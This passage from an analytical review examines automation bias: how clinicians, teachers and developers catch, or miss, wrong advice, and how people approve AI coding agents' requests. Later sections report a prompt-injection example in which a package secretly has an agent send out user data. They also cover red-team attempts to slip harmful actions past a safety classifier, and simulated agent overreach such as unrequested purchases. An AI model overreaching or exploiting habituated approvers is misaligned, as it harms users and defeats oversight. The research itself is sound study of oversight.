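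The degree of automation did affect how students checked. All three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses, but students whose aid also carried out the repair took about 21 seconds to accept one, compared with 28 seconds for the others. To verify the most complex faults, students had to operate some controls and watch the effect, and those whose aid did the repairs often skipped this step. Manzey and colleagues think these students were used to leaving the controls alone during repairs and did the same when checking. Users who let an AI agent do all the practical work might likewise become less willing to run a test themselves before approving its changes.

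Lorenz and colleagues (2002) got the opposite result in a similar simulation with an aid that acted by itself unless the user vetoed it. These users spent more time checking than people whose aid only recommended actions. They had a fixed interval in which to veto and could not shorten it by confirming early. A compulsory delay may therefore encourage checking, but Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

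### Whether sparse checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove complacency. People with several things to watch should look at each one only as often as its failure rate and importance justify. Even someone who follows the best schedule will miss failures that occur between looks. To establish complacency, a researcher needs a standard for how often people should look and evidence that they look less often than that.

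In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who glanced at the gauge every 17 seconds, and always noticed when it was red, would catch 10/17, or 59%, of the failures that the aid did not announce. Students with the aid caught 59% of all unannounced events. Their misses alone do not show whether glancing every 17 seconds would have been too seldom, because glancing more often might have made them worse at following the target.

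Other results from the experiment suggest that the students with the aid checked the gauges too rarely. If they had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have followed the target better than students without an aid. But Skitka found no significant difference in tracking, the task that needed the most attention, and students with the aid found the work just as difficult as those without it.

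Manzey and colleagues answered the objection more directly by working out in advance which readings a student needed to verify each diagnosis. By this standard, the seven students who made incomplete checks were complacent and the 11 who opened everything were not. The standard is stricter than the one Moray and Inagaki had in mind because it doesn't account for the effort of checking. The inequality for deciding whether to check implies that skipping a reading can be sensible when faults are rare and the reading takes effort to obtain. But the standard is also too lenient, because a reading counts as checked once the student has opened it.

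The objection is weaker for approvals than for monitoring. A request to send a file is still there after the user has looked away for ten seconds. Someone who approves it unread has chosen not to check it, and can defend that choice only by arguing that checking would have taken more effort than it was worth.

Excessive trust, which researchers have often blamed for automation bias, does not explain Skitka's results well. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated 81% on average, and they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. People can apparently hand over a job to a system without thinking that the system is especially good at it.

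Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, also argue that excessive trust and limited attention don't fully explain the bias. They reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. Besides trust, they point to people's knowledge of AI, their professional expertise, their cognitive profile and the difficulty of verifying the advice. The life-support experiments support the role of difficulty, since students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. But because Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, it is difficult to tell from their review which factors stop people from looking and which stop them from taking in what they see.

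Jovchevski and colleagues, who are philosophers and researchers on human–AI interaction, ask what an approver who shows automation bias has done wrong. In *weak* automation bias, people follow a system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, which Jovchevski and colleagues regard as negligence when the stakes are high. In *strong* automation bias, people have attended to the contrary evidence but still defer to the system as a higher authority. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this a failure to exercise one's own judgement and a threat to one's autonomy. Neither charge applies if the evidence was beyond reasonable reach, for instance because of the workload or the design of the system, so an approver who has 200 requests to answer in an hour may be blameless.

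Jovchevski and colleagues use the example of a loan officer to answer the objection that strong automation bias is often just sensible deference by people who are unsure of themselves. The officer tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer follows the system because it has usually been right, despite knowing that its training data included too few people with irregular incomes. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, however unsure the officer felt. But whether it was biased doesn't seem to depend on the outcome, since a careful decision can also turn out badly. The officer's mistake was to rely on the system's general record despite having a specific reason to doubt it in this case.

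There is some experimental evidence that people follow AI advice against their own judgement. In a study by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants decided whether to cooperate with another player, whose past choices they could see. Of those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when given advice to do so that was labelled as coming from an AI system. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

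Strong automation bias was rare in the life-support experiment. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, only one clearly fits the description, having known that the readings contradicted it. Six made incomplete checks, which fits the description of weak automation bias. The other four fit neither description. They opened every reading that the check required, so it is hard to call them negligent. But they did not take in what they read, and they can hardly have deferred to the aid over a contradiction they had not noticed.

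## How professionals respond to wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead professionals with years of training, such as radiologists who read mammograms, as well as people who have only just learned a task, like the students in the life-support experiments. There was evidence of this before present-day AI. In a 2012 review of research on automation bias, Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a computer system raised clinicians' risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

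A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system suggested the correct category for each of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and then a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

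| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most mammograms wrong when the system gave them wrong advice. Inexperienced radiologists were the most easily swayed when the system suggested too high a category, which in a clinic could mean needless tests for a healthy woman.

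The study used no AI system; the researchers made up the suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying the percentages to real screening, because the readings had no consequences and 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make. However, radiologists might follow a wrong suggestion even more often if they met one only once in several hundred cases, because people tend to catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare.

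### Separating the advice from the case

A more serious difficulty is that the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, and nobody knows how the same radiologists would have done with no advice. Right advice probably raised the figures in the first column. If so, the difference between the columns exaggerates the harm of wrong advice.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, also measured performance without advice. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums and asked whether each was normal, had fluid behind it or had an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses from an invented AI system that was right about 18 of them and wrong about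 three.

| Photographs | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 on which the AI was right | 67% | 83% |
| 3 on which the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% |
| All 21 | 64% | 75% |

Suppose a clinic examined 2,100 eardrums with this advisor and the same rates held. Compared with working alone, its doctors would get 288 more diagnoses right among the 1,800 cases where the advisor was right, and 48 fewer among the 300 where it was wrong. The clinic would see a clear improvement overall, but it would not discover that its doctors did worse on the 300 unless somebody checked those cases separately.

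The gain on the first group and the loss on the second are both 16 percentage points. If people went on responding in the same way, the advisor would therefore keep raising average accuracy until half its suggestions were wrong. (A tally of individual answers in the same paper implies a smaller gain on the 18 photographs, to 78%, which would put the break-even point at about 40%.)

The table also shows how much the comparison in the mammography experiment can overstate the harm of wrong advice. With advice, participants correctly judged 83% of the photographs that the AI got right and 25% of those it got wrong. This difference of 58 points is almost the same as the 60 points among inexperienced radiologists. But only 16 of the 58 points come from the harm of wrong advice. Another 16 come from the benefit of right advice, and the remaining 26 were present before anyone saw advice, because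 the three photographs the AI got wrong were harder. We can't split the mammography figures this way, but they probably also include a good deal besides harm.

A weakness of Hedman's design is that everybody saw the photographs without advice first, so some of the improvement may come from the second look. If so, the second look should also have helped with the three wrongly advised photographs, and the true harm from the wrong advice would be somewhat larger than 16 points.

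Results differ considerably when the AI system's mistakes fall on easier cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, the professionals who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them. The study used a real AI system that was right about only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone and then with the system's help. With that help, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.5% on examinations the system got wrong and rose from 49.2% to 62.6% on those it got right. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers.

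The radiographers' small loss is encouraging, but it is based on only 39 final decisions. Before they saw any advice, the participants were correct about 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and more of them used a phone than a diagnostic screen. Their average trust in AI fell from about 4 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, which suggests they noticed something was wrong with the system.

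### Advice in ordinary language

The suggestions in these experiments were categories, probabilities or markings on an image. A language model can also give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, which may sound convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, first posted in 2025) tested how doctors respond to such advice in a trial. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for three of the cases.

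Doctors who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model. Doing so was optional, and the effect would presumably have been larger if everyone had consulted it. Because both groups were offered suggestions, this trial, like the mammography experiment, does not show how much worse the doctors did than they could have done alone. It also does not show whether the course helped, since every doctor had taken it.

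In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine doctors to accept or reject recommendations, which is closer to what an approver does. Each participant judged 21 short cases, ten with a correct recommendation and 11 with a wrong one. After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost ten points. Even so, they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, catching only 50%. They rejected 16.5% of the correct ones, counting 50 missing answers as rejections, as Choudhury and colleagues did.

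The participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. As Choudhury and colleagues point out, these averages do not show whether any particular person recognised an error before accepting it.

Signal detection theory offers a simpler explanation, which is that the participants mainly had trouble telling correct recommendations from wrong ones. If we treat them as a single reviewer, their two rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0, compared with about 1.3 for the volunteers who reviewed agents' requests for Hossain and colleagues. The participants also leaned towards acceptance, but this had little effect on their accuracy. With a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 69% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 31% of the correct ones, and the share of right decisions would have risen only from 66% to 69%.

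That is hardly surprising, because most of them were nurses judging diagnoses and treatment plans that a doctor would normally make. Choudhury and colleagues say they were not testing whether participants could diagnose or prescribe by themselves. They recruited through a paid online panel and did not verify anyone's profession. The 50% is better evidence about people who approve recommendations slightly outside their own expertise than about professionals doing their usual work. Many approvers may be in that position, since people often want an AI system's help with things they don't know enough about.

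### Teachers and the harsh grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a wrong grade that was very easy to check. Each teacher was shown a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

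In the harsh version, the teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade when the proposal came from a colleague and 1.59 points when it came from the AI system. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

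The gaps themselves are more worrying than the 22% figure that has attracted attention. Teachers could have worked out the right grade by counting to five, yet when a three-point error was harsh, they corrected only about half of it on average, whoever had supposedly made it. They corrected even less when the error was lenient, leaving gaps of 1.93 points with a colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI label. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* accurately reports that teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates regardless of the source, but they did so rather badly in both cases.

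Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Much of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be deference to any advice, and an organisation that replaces an AI advisor with a human one shouldn't expect the problem to disappear.

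Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the AI label to perceived competence, arguing that teachers took strictness as a sign that the AI system was good at grading. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a grade, so their answers may partly justify the choice. The explanation is also hard to follow, because the paper reports that teachers thought human graders were more competent in both versions, but attributes the effect in the harsh version to a belief that the AI system was more competent.

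The label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, and no clear effect on the others. Monash Business School presents the first group as the most likely to defer to AI. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because some differences between groups were too uncertain to show that one group deferred more than another. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching.

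### Evidence that professionals resist bad advice

Some studies have found that professionals rely mostly on their own judgment. Küper and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists on classifying images of skin. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but relied little on AI overall and heavily on themselves. The dermatologists were specialists working in their own field, unlike the nurses who judged diagnoses.

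However, low reliance did not necessarily protect them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study. It reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this means the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold), while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to significantly below what participants achieved alone. A group can ignore most advice and still do worse because of the wrong advice it follows.

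Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue more generally that experiments exaggerate automation bias by testing the wrong people on the wrong tasks. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who did things like predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. Two more studies tested people with relevant expertise on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three combined real experts with realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts and realistic tasks. (The breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.)

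The argument is plausible, and it is a good reason to distrust estimates that come only from online workers. But a handful of studies that differ in many ways can't show which difference matters. A study may also find no bias because it was too small to detect it, and specialists are harder to recruit in large numbers. The mammography experiment is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, because the radiologists did a task very like their daily work and most of them still followed wrong suggestions. Sánchez reports a similar case, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI system had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% with its help. These were omission errors by professionals doing their usual job, although the researchers had deliberately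 chosen a set with many AI errors.

### Expertise, stakes, incentives and difficulty

In the eardrum experiment, experienced doctors did better than medical students when given wrong advice, mainly because they knew more to begin with. Doctors with at least 11 years of experience correctly judged 36% of the photographs that came with wrong advice, compared with 17% for the students. Without advice, the doctors had correctly judged 56% and the students 35%. Wrong advice therefore lowered the doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points and the students' by 18.

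Experience appears slightly more protective when the measure includes only people whose first answer was right, but the difference is modest for a decade of practice. Based on the ratios that Hedman and colleagues report, about 47% of these answers became wrong after wrong advice among the most experienced doctors, compared with about 55% among doctors with five years of experience or less.

Two smaller studies found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when they saw them without the markings and 23% when they saw them with the markings. That share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced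 readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from 30 readings.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested 21 clinicians on records of children who might have autism. When the AI system was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of their diagnoses right, while fully trained ones got 67% right. The reported percentages imply that this large gap is based on only about ten diagnoses. The trained clinicians also did slightly worse when the system was right (56%), so part of the pattern is probably due to chance.

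The effect of stakes is harder to test, since researchers can't give doctors wrong advice about real patients. Doctors who are responsible for a patient may not check more carefully than volunteers with a questionnaire. In the prevalence study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, although that may be because cancer was rarer in the clinic.

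The best evidence from real practice is more reassuring. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, almost 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. If radiologists had often accepted false suspicions from the AI system, the rate would probably have been higher with AI support. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were also no more common with AI support, so there was no sign that radiologists were missing many cancers because the system had not flagged them.

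These results are consistent with the experiments. An advisor that is seldom wrong does little total harm, even if people follow its wrong advice nearly every time. The trial shows that radiologists and a good AI system can work safely together, but it does not report how often the radiologists caught the system's mistakes, so a hospital could not infer from it what would happen if somebody tampered with the system.

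None of these experiments compared participants who were paid for accuracy with participants who were not, so the effect of incentives is largely unknown. Choudhury and colleagues awarded points and gave immediate feedback, and participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The Greek teachers earned a 50-cent charity donation regardless of the grade they gave. A strong incentive might have made the teachers count the answers more carefully, but it could not have given the nurses medical knowledge they lacked. Time pressure made no visible difference in the nurses' experiment. Participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations and those with no limit accepted 49.5%, although the two groups saw different cases.

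Difficulty explains more of the variation than the other factors do. Wrong advice did the most damage when participants struggled to judge the case themselves, as with the three eardrums that only 41% could diagnose without help. It did much less damage on the easier X-rays that the faulty system got wrong. In the nurses' experiment, an exploratory analysis found that participants' trust distinguished less well between right and wrong recommendations on cases they considered difficult. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, found that the effort of making a correction also matters.

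But difficulty can't fully explain the errors, because the teachers had the answers in front of them. A proposed number seems to pull people's judgement towards it even when they could easily work out the right one. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it may explain much of the mammography result too. BI-RADS has several neighbouring categories, and a radiologist torn between two of them may choose the suggested one. If that category is wrong, the experiment counts it as an error, but it wouldn't necessarily change the patient's care.

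### When the pair does worse than the machine

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI system. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports a similar conclusion from a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI systems did not outperform the AI systems alone.

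Over-reliance cannot explain this shortfall, because someone who accepted everything from a stronger AI system would do as well as the system. The loss has to come from people rejecting correct advice or never taking it in. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, but the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors, which would fit the dermatologists' low reliance.

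Human approval can easily lower accuracy. Suppose an advisor is correct 92% of the time, and the approver has the same catch rate and false rejection rate as the participants in the nurses' experiment. Out of 100 recommendations, the approver catches four of the eight wrong ones but also rejects about 15 of the 92 correct ones. If each rejection makes a wrong answer correct or a correct answer wrong, accuracy falls from 92% to 81%. An approver who catches half of the errors could reject at most about 4% of the correct recommendations without lowering accuracy.

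The calculation counts every error equally, so it doesn't show that the approver is useless. If following a wrong recommendation did more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the same approver would be worth having. That might be true when prescribing a drug that could kill the patient, since a needless rejection only causes a delay while somebody checks the dose, but it is unlikely to be true when grading homework.

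## Approving the actions of AI agents

A radiologist working with an AI system judges one case at a time, but someone working with an AI agent may have to answer dozens of requests in an afternoon, most of them for harmless actions such as opening a file or running a test. Long before such agents existed, researchers studied a similar problem with the frequent security warnings in browsers and on phones. They attribute much of the warnings' failure to habituation.

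### How attention to a repeated prompt fades

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked habituation over a working week. On each of five days, 15 people lay in a brain scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each. The images included 40 security warnings, each of which appeared four times a day. An eye tracker counted how often a person's gaze came to rest on part of an image, and the average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within each day, activity in the brain's visual areas also weakened as a warning was repeated. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in these areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure.

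Some of the attention returned overnight. The eye-tracking estimates imply that a warning lost about 0.76 of these fixations between its first and fourth appearance in a day and regained about 0.37, about half of the loss, by the next day.

The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. The shorter reading time is not in itself a failure, since people who already know the text have little reason to reread it, but they may not notice when it changes. Vance and colleagues summarise two experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues that tested this. In the first, from 2013, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the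 box more often cut the share who noticed immediately by about two-thirds.

Laboratory sessions contain far more warnings than people normally see, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. Participants installed apps on their phones and saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day about what an app could access. Even at that rate, they heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. Warnings that kept changing in appearance, for example with a new colour or a small animation, lost much less of their effect. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports a 20% benefit from these changes. A new colour can draw attention back to a prompt, but it doesn't help anyone judge the request.

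AI agents make habituation more likely than phones do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's programming agent, Claude Code, prompts developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. That leaves little time for attention to recover. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An agent also puts a different command into the same box each time, whereas a browser's warning about an unsafe website always means much the same thing. An approver who has learned to ignore the box therefore stops reading the command, which is the only part that varies.

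Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 34% said they had become less careful over time, 34% said they skimmed requests, and 21% said they approved by default. Forty-eight percent said they read requests carefully, although people probably overestimate how careful they are.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

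In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether approvers notice a request they should clearly refuse. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

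The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic compared this with "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap between the two sets of decisions can be calculated from the published counts.

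| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to the classifier would have made almost no difference. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, where their help was most needed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

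Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline fits habituation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click than the others. Habituation within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. An approver who never tired would therefore still have been a poor safeguard. Some testers may already have had the habit of approving from earlier work.

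The rarity of dangerous commands may explain more of the misses. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were malicious and volunteers caught 45% of them, whereas the testers saw only one dangerous command in a whole session. If the testers could tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones as well as those volunteers could (a d′ of about 1.3), but refused only 1% of the legitimate ones, they would catch about 14% of the unsafe ones, close to the actual result. This is only suggestive, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts.

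### How far the result carries over

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, and approving without reading was a sensible way to save time. Developers seem to take the setting into account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in an isolated environment. But people who know that somebody is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The catch rate at work is probably higher than 13.6%, but nobody has measured it.

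The result is more worrying because the command was so obviously dangerous. Anyone who read and understood the prompt should have refused, so the experiment mostly measured whether people read prompts. Under the same conditions, people would presumably catch a subtler fault, such as the request to send report.csv, less often, because reading the prompt would not be enough to reveal it. But a command that is clearly dangerous to a security engineer may not be to everyone, and the participants' expertise is uncertain. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of its article but developers in the chart caption.

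Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. The article announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and the company says the change lets its models work longer without interruption. This interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but the company decided what to measure and publish. The most important omission is the false rejection rate, the share of harmless commands that auto mode would have stopped. Anthropic mentions that auto mode blocks something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, but not how often those blocks were correct.

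In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about attackers who plant instructions in material that an agent reads, and would like independent confirmation that auto mode resists them. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program, which secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this. A human approver would have much the same difficulty, because the request looks like an ordinary step in setting up software. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

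Other tests of auto mode are encouraging but hard to interpret. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tried 720 attacks with planted instructions against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the latest models without auto mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The safety company Apollo Research tried to get harmful actions past the classifier, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These miss rates are more relevant to a compromised advisor, although the attacks were synthetic and Anthropic warns against applying the rates to ordinary use.

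Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves. If they prefer manual approval for riskier work, those sessions would contain more harm even with equally effective safeguards.

Field data on approvals come from real use rather than an artificial setting, but they don't reveal a catch rate. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. Better evidence comes from what users do to avoid the prompts, which leaves per-action approval with a catch rate of zero for the actions nobody sees. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users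 have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. But rejecting a plan often just means asking for a different one before the agent has done any work, so the figure does not show that users would notice a corrupted plan. The rejection rate fits the findings of *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. Besides watching agents and reviewing their work afterwards, the developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent.

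### Code that passes its tests

Approvers who examine an agent's work closely can still miss a fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, along with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had a *silent defect*, an error the tests did not detect. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, participants could read and edit it, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

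They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt failed.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but not the right one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
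| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

An approver who recognises a fault can refuse the work without knowing how to repair it. If recognising a fault counts as catching it, the catch rate was 32 out of 71, or 45%.

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example provided or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this defect, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total was not zero. Two-thirds of the people who missed a silent defect never checked for any particular problem. Overlooked evidence explained many of the errors in the life-support experiments but only five of the 43 misses here.

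Telling approvers to check more might not help. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants already did more than run the required tests. Success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. In the later tasks, more of them chose checks that exposed the defect and understood the results, though they did not check more often.

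Participants seldom realised that they had missed something. They rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%), and average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Approvers asked to escalate the cases they were unsure about would therefore escalate few of the faulty ones. Time spent was a better indicator than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

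Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether an obvious mistake made people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between them. The second figure comes from six people. The researchers say a single success may be enough to restore trust, but they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

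Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure fixed 39% of the silent defects. If a failure made people more careful only for a while, the rate should have returned to about 39% rather than fallen to 9%. A correct task might leave people less careful than they were at the start, but chance or the difficulty of particular tasks is at least as likely to explain part of the gap.

The overall catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another task, and the researchers had not noticed such a difference in their pilot study. An organisation that tested its approvers on the billing defect would overestimate how well they would do against an attacker who used the other one.

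### Rules set in advance

Having people decide beforehand what an agent may do might help if they approve its requests too readily. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

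One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model had already approved eight of the necessary actions, and participants decided on the other ten. A third group first set four rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve each action | Automated review first | Own rules |
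|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

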